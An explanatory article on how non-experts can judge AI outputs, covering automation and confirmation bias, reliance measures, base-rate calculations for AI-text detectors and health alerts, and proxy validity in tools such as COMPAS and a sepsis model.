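# How non-experts can judge whether an AI output is reliable: base rates, validity and bias

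## What judging an AI output involves

Judging an AI output means deciding whether, and how far, to act on what an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces, such as an alarm, a risk score, a suggested diagnosis or a written answer. Teachers, police officers, nurses and loan officers now receive such outputs at work, and few of them can inspect the system or redo its analysis. Research on the problem began with automation in aviation, long before chatbots, and has found that people both follow machines that are wrong and overrule machines that are right.

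A fraud investigation in Fargo, North Dakota, shows the decision in practice. In 2025 the police department in neighbouring West Fargo was using Clearview AI, a facial recognition product that searches billions of internet photos. *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* (Sottile, 2026) reports that the software identified a potential suspect with features similar to those of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee. West Fargo shared that report with Fargo, whose investigators had to decide whether to act on it. West Fargo did not have enough evidence to charge anyone over the fraud in its own city, and it forwarded no charges. Fargo pursued the case against Lipps after what its police chief describes as additional steps independent of AI, although it remains unclear what other evidence tied her to the crimes. She spent more than five months in jail over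 offences in a state she says she had never visited. The chief later called his department's reliance on information from the other agency's system "part of the issue".

### Kinds of output, kinds of non-expert

Accepting an output means different things depending on the output's form. Some systems put a case into a category, which the reader can only accept or reject. In October 2025, a camera system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County flagged a student, Taki Allen, who had a bag of chips, as possibly carrying a gun. The state's inspector general for education found that Allen's hand movement had set off the alert, the local newspaper The Banner reported. According to the timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), the alert came at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. The principal nevertheless reported it to the school's police officer at 7:17,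 and the first patrol officer arrived at 7:23 in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. That report no longer included that the gun was only a possibility or that the alert was meant for review.

Other outputs are scores, and a reader can adjust their own estimate part of the way towards them. Researchers measure this adjustment as the weight of advice, which is the change from the first to the final estimate divided by the gap between the first estimate and the advice. If a pathologist first estimates that 30% of the cells in a tissue image are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 50% and settles on 40%, the weight of advice is 0.5. People typically move only about 30% of the way towards outside advice, according to earlier work cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026).

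A free-form answer is harder to accept or reject whole, because it can be right in one part and wrong or incomplete in another. *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* (Lungu and Johnson, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that credits Thomas Edison with inventing the light bulb but omits Joseph Swan, who invented one at about the same time. Free-form text also reads well whether or not it is true, and *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) lists mistaking fluency for correctness as a mark of non-expert use. When a flag comes with a written explanation, the reader has to judge both, because the explanation can be faulty when the flag is correct or plausible when it is wrong. Explanations can still help. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answering law school admission questions did best when the AI's suggestion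 came with a written rationale, but they still recovered from only 47.5% of its wrong suggestions.

A non-expert here is someone who must judge an output but lacks expertise in the subject, in AI, or in both. A doctor reading an AI diagnosis knows medicine but usually not AI, so they may spot an implausible diagnosis without knowing which kinds of patient the system handles badly. A software engineer reading the same diagnosis knows AI but not medicine. A lay reviewer, such as someone using a symptom checker at home, may lack both kinds of expertise.

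Researchers use the word "expert" in different ways. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) uses it for people who see themselves as highly expert, whatever their credentials. Its review of earlier work finds that subject experts tend to discount even superior advice, while novices tend to follow even poor advice. Most of the experimental evidence concerns novices. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when they should, and 20 of them had recruited lay people or online crowd workers. Applying their findings to a nurse or a detective therefore requires some caution.

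### Reliability, consistency and validity

The reliability, consistency and validity of an AI output are easy to confuse. Reliability is how often outputs of this kind are right for the purpose at hand. Consistency is whether the system produces the same result when given the same case again. Validity is whether the output measures or answers what people think it does.

Each can fail while the other two hold. Suppose a school uses an AI system to mark essays, and needs the marks only to decide who passes, with a pass mark of 50.

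- The system gives one essay 71 on Monday and 76 on Tuesday, and other essays wobble in the same way. Its marks follow the quality of the writing and every pass or fail comes out right. Only consistency has failed.
- The system returns the same mark every time, and its marks follow the quality of the writing, but it is eight marks too harsh. Essays that deserve 55 fail. Only reliability has failed.
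- The system returns the same mark every time and passes the right students, but what it actually measures is length, and in this year's class the longer essays happen to be the better ones. Only validity has failed, and the school will find out when students learn to pad.

Consistency is the easiest of the three to check, because it doesn't require a correct answer to compare with. It is also the easiest to overrate. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) had an AI system grade the same 15 handwritten exam papers twice, a week apart. No exam's grade changed, and the two sets of totals agreed at 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But the system's marks agreed more closely with each other than with the human marker's, so judging the system by its consistency would overestimate its accuracy.

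Consistency also depends on what counts as the same case. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) tested two chatbot models on 15 questions about bird flu, asked both in identical wording and in reworded versions. The models differed in how their consistency on identical questions compared with their consistency on reworded ones, so a user who repeats a question word for word does not learn how much the answer would change if the question were rephrased.

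Psychologists and many computer scientists use "reliability" to mean consistency, which can mislead anyone who reads the research. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using AI models as judges, defines reliability by whether repeating a test gives the same result. A vendor that calls a product "highly reliable" may therefore mean only that its outputs are consistent.

Validity is the hardest property to judge from a number. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), which proposes psychological-style tests for AI systems, warns that a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) should not merely measure politeness. Police face searches raise the same difficulty. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, explains that when British forces search for a suspect after an incident, the system lists the most similar images, and an operator verifies matches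 before passing them to investigators. The software measures only similarity, so somebody has to establish by other means whether two photographs show the same person.

### Two biases that can produce the same mistake

Automation bias is accepting an output with too little scrutiny because a machine produced it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them, and notes evidence of it in medical diagnosis. It can lead people to act on a wrong output (an error of commission) or miss a problem because the system did not flag it (an error of omission). Subject expertise does not remove it. Among 28 pathology experts, Rosbach and colleagues found that wrong AI advice overturned a correct first assessment about 7% of the time.

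Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, read and weigh evidence so that it supports what one already believes, whether or not a machine is involved. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) treat it as more general than automation bias and as a separate threat to people who check AI answers.

Two detectives might accept the same wrong face match for different reasons. The first has no suspect and accepts the name because software supplied it, which is automation bias. This detective would have checked the name if it had come from a hesitant witness, but would have accepted a stranger's name from the software. The second has suspected the matched woman for weeks and accepts the name because it fits, which is confirmation bias. This detective would have welcomed her name from the hesitant witness too, but would have asked about the software's error rate if it had named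 a stranger. Someone who sees only that both detectives accepted the match can't tell the two biases apart. A warning that software makes mistakes may help against automation bias, but it does little against confirmation bias and may even give people a reason to dismiss unwelcome results.

One bias can also follow another. Once a person accepts the machine's answer, it becomes a belief, and confirmation bias can affect any later check.

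### Four outcomes and two ratios

Researchers judge how well a person uses AI advice by comparing what the person thought before seeing it with what they decided afterwards. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) presents the most developed scheme for doing this. It treats reliance as behaviour and trust as an attitude. For example, a customer may distrust a bank adviser but still follow the advice because it is the best option available.

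The person answers, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. If there are only two possible answers and the person and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. The person can then keep their answer or switch, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are for an invented website moderator who sorts hotel reviews into genuine and fake and has disagreed with the AI ten times. Schemmer and colleagues used the same task in their experiment.

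| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the AI's | Correct AI reliance | 5 |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own | Correct self-reliance | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the AI's | Over-reliance | 3 |

Two ratios summarise the table:

Relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance) = 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83

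Relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance) = 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25

Relative AI reliance measures how often the moderator switched to the correct answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right. Relative self-reliance measures how often the moderator kept a correct first answer when the AI's advice was wrong. Both range from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal.

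The moderator gets six of the ten answers right. A colleague who accepted the AI's advice every time without reading it would also get six right, scoring 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance. The moderator's care did not improve the result because the moderator switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (75% of cases) as when it was right (83%). The moderator lacks discrimination, the ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones, which is separate from a general readiness to accept or reject advice. Someone who switched in four of the six cases where the AI was right, and held firm in three of the four where it was wrong, would accept less advice and get seven right.

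In practice, people probably can't score 1 on both ratios. Some AI errors follow a pattern that a person can learn to recognise, and others are random. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if every error were random, the best policy would be to always follow the AI if it is better on average than the person, and never if it is worse. Judging each output separately helps only when there is some recognisable pattern to the errors.

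The ratios leave out every case in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. Suppose the moderator and the AI also gave matching answers on 30 other reviews, 27 of them correct, and the moderator left all 30 unchanged. A moderator who never looked at the advice would have the same record as one who studied it, so these cases don't show whether the moderator relied on the AI. Counting them would inflate the result, because the moderator would appear to have followed correct advice in 32 of 33 cases, or 97%, when the advice changed a wrong answer in only five. Older measures do count them, and researchers still disagree about whether to do so. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that took the older view and ten that took Schemmer's.

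Because both ratios leave out cases of agreement, however, they can miss errors caused by confirmation bias. Someone whom this bias leads to accept a wrong output usually held the wrong answer already, so the case counts as agreement. Automation bias tends to show up as over-reliance, where the person replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The scheme also requires people to answer before they see the advice. People who see the output first, as the Fargo investigators did, leave no record of a first answer, and someone with no knowledge of the subject may not have one to give.

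### What each skill is for

Reasoning from base rates helps a person estimate how likely it is that a case flagged by an AI system is real. The base rate is how common something is in the relevant group before anyone examines the particular case, and base rate neglect is giving it too little weight. Developers tend to quote a system's sensitivity, the share of real cases that it flags, and sometimes its false-positive rate, the share of non-cases that it flags. Someone judging a flag needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are real, which can be low even for a good system when the thing it looks for is rare. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) notes that even physicians confuse sensitivity with positive predictive value. Natural frequencies, which restate probabilities as counts such as 95 out of 590 cases, make the confusion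 less likely.

Checking validity means asking whether the output is about the thing you have to decide. In Fargo, the warrant required identity, but the software only assessed resemblance. Guarding against confirmation bias means asking whether you would have accepted the output on the same evidence if it had supported the opposite conclusion.

AI literacy means knowing how AI systems work and fail, and being able to use and evaluate them. It supports all three skills but does not replace any of them. The skills are hardest to apply to text written to win over a particular reader. A personality-targeted message, for example, is written to persuade by fitting the recipient's measured or inferred psychological traits. The features that make it feel right to that reader have no bearing on whether it is true.

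## Working out what an alarm means when the thing looked for is rare

Suppose an instructor runs a student's essay through an AI-text detector, a program that classifies writing as human or machine-made, and the detector flags it. The instructor needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged essays that are AI-written. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, works through the problem for an imaginary detector with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

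### The calculation

1. Find the base rate. In Schnell's first case, 1% of the essays in the group are AI-written.
2. Find the sensitivity and the false-positive rate, here 95% and 5%.
3. Imagine 10,000 cases and split them by the base rate. That gives 100 AI-written essays and 9,900 human ones.
4. Count the true and false alarms. The detector flags 95% of the 100 AI-written essays, which is 95, and 5% of the 9,900 human ones, which is 495.
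5. Divide the true alarms by all the alarms: 95 ÷ (95 + 495) = 95 ÷ 590 = 0.16.

About 16% of the flags are correct, so roughly five in six flagged students wrote their own essays. The detector flags 95% of AI-written essays and only 5% of human-written ones, but it checks 99 human-written essays for every AI-written one, so it produces about five false flags for each correct one.

Now suppose that half of the 10,000 essays are AI-written. The same detector flags 4,750 of the 5,000 AI-written essays and 250 of the 5,000 human ones, so 95% of its flags are right. This figure happens to equal the sensitivity because, in this example, the two kinds of essay are equally common and the detector is equally good at identifying both.

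Textbooks write the calculation as Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

Probability that a flagged essay is AI-written = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate]

= (0.01 × 0.95) ÷ [(0.01 × 0.95) + (0.99 × 0.05)] = 0.0095 ÷ 0.0590 = 0.16

Multiplying the top and bottom by 10,000 turns this into 95 ÷ 590, so the theorem and the count are the same calculation. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) shows the same equivalence for breast screening. Of 1,000 women aged 40, 10 have cancer and 8 of those get a positive mammogram, as do 95 of the 990 without cancer. Both methods put the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer at 8 ÷ 103, or 7.8%.

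Odds make it quicker to try several base rates. The likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, here 95 ÷ 5 = 19, and a flag multiplies the odds by this ratio. A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. After a flag, the odds are 19 to 99, which gives a probability of 19 ÷ (19 + 99), again 16%.

### What "98% AI-generated" means

The percentage that many detectors print can mean different things. Most readers will take "98% AI-generated" as the probability that a machine wrote the essay, but Schnell notes that the number might instead be a rescaled model score, a rank against a reference collection, or the share of sentences that look machine-made. Turnitin is a company that checks student work for plagiarism and AI writing. Its *How should I review the AI Writing report?* defines the percentage as the total qualifying text in the submission that likely came from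 a language model. A score of 30% therefore means that the software marked 30% of that text, not that there is a 30% chance the student used AI. Turnitin's *AI writing detection in the classic report view* explains that the screen shows an asterisk instead of the exact figure for results from 1% to 19%, because false positives are more likely in that range.

Even a score that is a true probability depends on the base rate in the collection used to adjust the detector. Suppose a developer adjusts a detector on a collection in which half the essays are AI-written, until 98% of the essays that score 98% are AI-written. In that collection, the score raises the odds that an essay is AI-written from even to 49 to 1, a likelihood ratio of 49. In a class where 1% of essays are AI-written, the odds start at 1 to 99, so the same score raises them only to 49 to 99, a probability of 33%. A score of 100%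 could be right only if no human could have written the text, which Schnell considers an audacious claim about ordinary prose.

### Finding the error rates

Measuring a false-positive rate requires cases whose true answer is known. For AI-text detectors, text written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 usually works. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran the commercial detector GPTZero on essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. It flagged virtually none from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested GPTZero and another detector, Pangram, on 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and neither flagged any.

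Those results come from two products and two kinds of writing. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared several detectors on one set of academic texts from 2018 to 2022 and found false-positive rates from under 1% to nearly 100%. The rate can also depend on the writer. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written English essays by non-native speakers. The average false-positive rate was 61.3%. Isley and colleagues tested their newer detector for a gap between international and domestic applicants and found no evidence of one. An instructor therefore needs the false-positive rate for the product in use, measured recently on writers like those in the class.

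Even with no false positives, a test on 306 abstracts is too small to rule out a true false-positive rate of about 1%, which would produce 99 false flags among 9,900 human essays. Pangram caught about 81% of the machine-rewritten versions of those abstracts. If it did as well on the 100 AI-written essays in Schnell's first case, it would correctly flag 81, and fewer than half of its 180 flags would be right.

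### Choosing the reference group

The base rate should describe the group that the case belonged to before anyone tested it. A health alert shows how much the choice of group can matter. In September 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared an Apple Watch feature that uses machine learning to warn wearers of possible high blood pressure. The feature has a sensitivity of 41.2% and a false-positive rate of 7.7%, according to the figures that Lin (2026), in *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension*, reports from a validation study. Researchers then took base rates from a national health survey and worked out what an alert would mean for different people. University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch's Ability* (2026) gives the results by age:

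| Age group | Base rate | Probability after an alert | Probability without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |

An alert is more likely to be wrong than right for a 25-year-old, but it is right four times out of five for a 65-year-old. Getting no alert should reassure the younger person more, since a third of older wearers who get none still have high blood pressure. Using a narrower group gives a better estimate only if the figures for that group are reliable. For the under-30s, Lin reports error ranges of 11% to 17% for the base rate and 39% to 56% for the probability of high blood pressure after an alert.

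Good sources of base rates include national surveys, audits and an organisation's own records of how earlier cases turned out. The base rate has to count the same thing that the alarm flags. Isley and colleagues found that 56% of applicants in the 2025 cycle had submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classed as AI-written. An admissions officer judging one flagged essay needs the share of essays that are AI-written, not the share of applicants who submitted one. Each applicant wrote five essays, and in the two previous cycles those who used AI submitted an average of 2.32 AI-written essays. If that average held in 2025, only about a quarter of the essays were AI-written.

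The share of cases that a system flags is not a base rate, because it mixes true flags with false ones. In Schnell's first case the detector flags 590 of 10,000 essays, or 5.9%, which is nearly six times the true share. Someone who knows the error rates can work backwards:

Base rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate) = (5.9 − 5) ÷ (95 − 5) = 0.01

Isley and colleagues, by contrast, expect their 56% to be too low, because their detector raised almost no false alarms but probably missed some AI-written essays.

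### Working with an unknown base rate

Often nobody has counted. The sensible course is to work out the answer for the lowest and highest base rates that seem plausible, and see whether the decision changes between them. For Schnell's detector and 10,000 essays:

| Base rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
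| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 20% | 1,900 | 400 | 83% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |

An instructor who believes that between 1% and 10% of the class used AI can expect between 16% and 68% of flags to be right. Either figure could justify asking a student how they wrote the essay, but not a penalty based on the flag alone, because even at 68%, about one flagged student in three did nothing wrong.

True and false flags are equally common when the base rate equals the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the sensitivity and the false-positive rate. Here that is 5 ÷ 100, or 5%. People who can't put a number on the base rate but are confident that it is well below 5% can still conclude that most flags are false.

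### Selection before the test

People rarely test everyone, and who gets tested affects the base rate. The blood pressure feature is meant for people who don't know they have the condition, so the researchers left out everyone who already knew. The base rate for all adults would have been too high.

Testing only suspicious essays has the opposite effect, because it raises the base rate. Isley and colleagues asked admissions officers to judge a set of essays, about half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. Of the essays the officers thought were probably AI-written, GPTZero had also classed 68% as AI-written, so their suspicion roughly doubled the odds, from even to about 2 to 1. Suppose an instructor with equally good judgement teaches a class in which 1% of essays are AI-written, and runs only the suspicious ones through Schnell's detector. The base rate among the essays tested is then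 still only about 2%. The share of flags that are right rises from 16% to about 28%, so most flags are still wrong.

Even that improvement depends on the instructor and the detector reacting to different things. Karr and colleagues found that detector scores rose with the share of long words and academic vocabulary in a text. An instructor who suspects stiff, formal prose will pick out the human essays that a detector is most likely to flag wrongly, so the false-positive rate among those essays will be higher than the published one. The same overlap matters whenever someone combines a flag with their own evidence.

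### When ignoring the base rate is reasonable

Some evidence is conclusive whatever the base rate. Von Felten and colleagues give the example of haemorrhagic fever, which points only to dengue when the possible diseases are the common cold, influenza and dengue. Such a sign has a false-positive rate of zero, so every alarm is true however rare the disease.

The false-positive rate has to be tiny compared with the base rate, however, not just small in absolute terms. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, use a textbook problem in which every heroin user has fresh needle marks and only 0.19% of other people do. If 10 people in 100,000 use heroin, the marks appear on those 10 and on 190 others, so only 5% of people with the marks are users.

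A person can also leave out the base rate when their own records already reflect it. Suppose a fraud analyst has followed up the last 200 alerts from one system and found that 30 were real. The analyst can expect about 15% of similar alerts to be real without knowing how common fraud is. Adjusting that figure for the rarity of fraud would count the rarity twice. Psychologists call learning from cases as they occur natural sampling. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, quote a 1995 paper in which Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage argued that neglecting base rates is "perfectly rational in natural sampling". The shortcut fails if the mix of cases changes, for instance when the analyst moves to a branch with less fraud.

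### How well people reason from base rates

Most people get these problems wrong when the information comes as percentages. Hoffrage and colleagues describe a study in which 24 experienced physicians estimated the chance that a patient with a positive stool test had colon cancer. They knew that 0.3% of patients had the disease, that the test caught 50% of cancers and that it was wrongly positive in 3% of healthy patients. The correct answer is about 5%. The physicians' estimates ran from 1% to 99%, and only one physician came close. Another 24 physicians received the same facts as natural frequencies, and 16 found the answer.

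That gap is wider than usual. The main meta-analysis, by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs, compared the two formats across 20 years of research. An early report of it, *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (2016), drew 90 effects from 30 papers. *How to teach Bayesian reasoning*, by Steib, Büchter and colleagues, reports that in the version published in 2017, about 5% of people solved the problems when they saw probabilities and about 25% when they saw natural frequencies. Weber and colleagues put these figures at 4% and 24%.

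Researchers disagree about why counts help. According to one account, ecological rationality, people are used to learning from events they can count and find percentages harder. According to its main rival, the nested sets account, counts help because they show one group inside another, so a reader can see that the 95 correctly flagged essays are part of the 590 flagged ones. Fenwick and colleagues consider both accounts too narrow, because some people solve the percentage versions without help and others learn to. Both accounts support writing out the groups when judging an alarm.

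Even with natural frequencies, three-quarters of people fail to find the right answer. Weber and colleagues asked participants to write down their working and found that many had converted the counts back into percentages, which made the calculation harder again. The researchers suspect that school is partly to blame because it teaches pupils that percentages are the proper way to handle probability. Anyone using the five steps can avoid this by keeping to whole numbers until the final division. Courses that teach this arithmetic can raise the success rate considerably.

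The 95% of people who answered wrongly didn't necessarily neglect base rates. Some errors come from ignoring the false-positive rate, and others from giving the sensitivity as the answer. The problems also supply all three numbers, which a person at work would have to find, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether people would think to look for a base rate.

### When the AI has learned the wrong base rate

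Even someone who considers base rates carefully may be using an AI system trained on data in which something usually rare was common. For example, a screening tool trained during a dengue outbreak may suggest dengue too often elsewhere. In an experiment, von Felten and colleagues tested how such a tool affects its users.

The researchers created 300,000 synthetic patients with a cold, influenza or dengue, using symptom lists from medical websites. They trained one model on equal numbers of cases of each disease and another on cases that were about 90% dengue. The 46 participants were adults in the United Kingdom, recruited online, who on average rated their expertise in both medicine and AI below the middle of the scale. They read that the cold is the most common human disease, that influenza is common, and that dengue is very rare in Europe, with only six locally acquired cases. The researchers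 did not tell them how the models' training data differed.

Each person then judged 120 fictitious patients, 60 with each model. They saw which of ten unspecific symptoms a patient had, chose a disease, saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. That design allowed the researchers to calculate the two ratios devised by Schemmer and colleagues:

| | Balanced model | Dengue-heavy model |
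|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance (switching to the AI when it was right and the person wrong) | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Relative self-reliance (keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong) | 0.58 | 0.75 |

With the dengue-heavy model, participants resisted wrong advice better but also rejected nearly all of the right advice. Of the 46 people, 39 showed this self-reliant pattern with the dengue-heavy model, compared with 7 with the balanced one. The researchers' explanation is that people noticed the model's lopsided errors and stopped listening to it. People may also have rejected the advice because much of it, including some that was correct, was a diagnosis of dengue, which they had just read is very rare.

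Their answers still moved towards dengue. Advice from the balanced model lowered the odds of choosing dengue over a cold to 0.79 times their earlier level, while advice from the dengue-heavy model raised them to about 1.6 times their earlier level. The second change divided by the first gives the odds ratio of 2.00, which compares the effects of the two models' advice.

The participants' first guesses, made before they saw any advice about the patient, also drifted. As the trials went on, people using the balanced model guessed dengue less often, while those using the dengue-heavy model guessed it slightly more often. They seem to have learned a false base rate from the AI, even though they rejected most of its suggestions. This makes the reliance ratios harder to interpret, because they treat the first guess as free of the AI's influence.

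The experiment gives weaker evidence that participants neglected base rates before they received any advice. They initially chose dengue less often than a cold, as its rarity would suggest, but influenza about as often as a cold. The researchers interpreted the second result as partial neglect, though it could also have occurred because the two illnesses look alike when the symptoms are unspecific.

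These findings come from 46 people diagnosing invented patients, and the researchers decided to analyse the drift only after registering their plan for the study. They also accept that anchoring, the pull of an answer one has just seen, could explain part of the pattern. On test data the balanced model was right 82% of the time and the dengue-heavy one 73%, but the researchers showed participants 30 right and 30 wrong suggestions from each. This made the two models look equally accurate and supplied enough errors to calculate the ratios, but participants saw an AI that was wrong half the time. People using a tool that is usually right might reject less of its advice and might absorb its false base rate faster. The cases shown with the balanced model were also spread evenly across the three diseases, despite what participants had read about dengue, so the experiment can't show whether following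 the true base rates would have made their diagnoses more accurate.

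## Checking that the output measures what it is taken to measure

Every figure in a base-rate calculation depends on what somebody counted as a real case. Suppose a bank trains a fraud alarm on the accounts its investigators closed in earlier years, and 80% of its alarms are counted as right. That means investigators would close 80% of the flagged accounts, but some of those customers may have committed no fraud. The calculation can't reveal this error because its base rate also comes from the closures.

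Five questions help a non-expert check for this kind of mismatch. They are listed roughly in order of the effort they take, easiest first, and a bad enough answer to any of them is a reason to stop.

1. What exactly does the output mean? The screen and the help page often settle this.
2. What did the developer train or test the system to predict? The documentation should say, and otherwise the supplier can.
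3. Has anyone tested the system on cases like these? This may take a search for published tests, or a small test of one's own.
4. Does the output stay the same when the case is reworded? With a chatbot this takes a minute and can come earlier. With a closed scoring system it may be impossible.
5. Does an independent source agree? This usually costs most, because somebody has to do separate work.

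### What the output means

It helps to write the output as a claim that could be false. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and many American hospitals run a model that scores each patient's risk of it from 0 to 100. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that these scores are not percentage risks, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. A nurse can safely write only that the patient's score is above or below the hospital's alert threshold.

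Whether face recognition software reports a "match" also depends on the confidence threshold it is set to. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's Rekognition service, at its default setting, to compare members of the US Congress with a database of mugshots, and got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that police should set the threshold at 95% or 99%. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, report that Amazon had promoted the service with thresholds of 80% or 85%, and that at least one police client said it did not know the default needed changing.

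Raji and colleagues sorted 283 reported failures of AI systems by cause, and their first category is tasks that no system could do. In 2020, for example, researchers at Harrisburg University announced software to predict criminality from a person's face. Critics replied that faces and criminality are plausibly linked only through biased decisions about whom to call a criminal. High accuracy would show only that the software reproduced those decisions.

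### What the system learned to predict

Much of what people want to know about a person, such as how dangerous or ill they are, leaves no direct record. Developers therefore train systems on a proxy, which is something that does leave a record. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call what people want to know the construct, and trace many unfair results to a mismatch between the construct and its proxy. Construct validity is how well the output captures the construct. It is a matter of degree, and they set out seven kinds of evidence for it.

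COMPAS, an American tool, scores defendants' risk of reoffending, but its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Under that definition, a person whom police arrest by mistake is a reoffender, but a person who commits a burglary and escapes notice is not.

Some models that select patients for extra care use cost as a proxy for need. If two patients are equally ill, the one with less access to doctors will have lower medical bills and so will get a lower score. Jacobs and Wallach describe an analysis of one such model by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues. Only 18% of the patients the model selected were Black, and Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy.

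If such a model predicts costs well, a test against later bills will show high criterion validity, which is how closely an output agrees with a separately recorded outcome. An accuracy figure normally measures criterion validity, so its usefulness depends on which outcome somebody chose to record.

A non-expert can find the proxy by asking the supplier what had to happen for a case to count as positive in the training data. This is usually a recorded event, such as an arrest, a bill or a prescription. They can then consider who might have the condition but not the recorded event, or the reverse. Subject expertise helps more than AI expertise with this, because a nurse is more likely than a software engineer to know which patients tend to go untreated.

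Implausible results are a warning sign that is easy to spot. One model that rated teachers by their pupils' test scores gave an experienced New York teacher, Tim Clifford, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. In Britain, the company running an English test for visa applicants used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the test for others, and identified 97% of UK tests as suspicious. As Raji and colleagues recount, the Home Office lacked the expertise to validate the results and did not at that stage ask an expert, but it began cancelling visas anyway. Experts on the two sides later put the error rate at between 1% and 30%. Psychologists say that a measure whose results look plausible has face validity, but this proves little, since COMPAS scores probably look plausible too.

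### A sepsis alarm, as claimed and as found

Epic Systems, an American supplier of medical records software, makes the sepsis model. It developed the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues then tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals for *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

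They compared its ranking of patients with the developer's figures by using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* sets out how the two tests differed:

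| | Developer | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| What counted as sepsis | Cases billed as sepsis | A definition closer to that of US health agencies |
| When sepsis began | When a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics | When the patient met the definition, leaving out alerts that came after a clinician had acted |
| AUC | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.63 |

An AUC doesn't tell a nurse what an alert means, but the counts from Michigan do:

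| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity was 843 ÷ 2,552, or 33%, and its false-positive rate was 6,128 ÷ 35,903, or 17%. Its positive predictive value was 843 ÷ 6,971, or 12%. The chance that a patient had sepsis was about 7% overall, 12% with an alert and still 5% without one. Even a correct alert often came too late to help. Only 183 of the 843 patients the model caught had not received timely antibiotics, so about one alert in 38 was for a patient whose treatment it might have sped up.

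Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, blames the proxy used for sepsis. Hospitals differ in what they bill as sepsis, and clinicians miss some cases. Epic had in effect trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The first version even used antibiotics as an input. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* gives figures that fit this explanation. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 63% when it used data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% when it used data from before they ordered a blood culture. Singh thinks the two sides disagree about what sepsis is and when it starts, not about Epic's calculations, and that the developer's definition is not the one that matters to patients.

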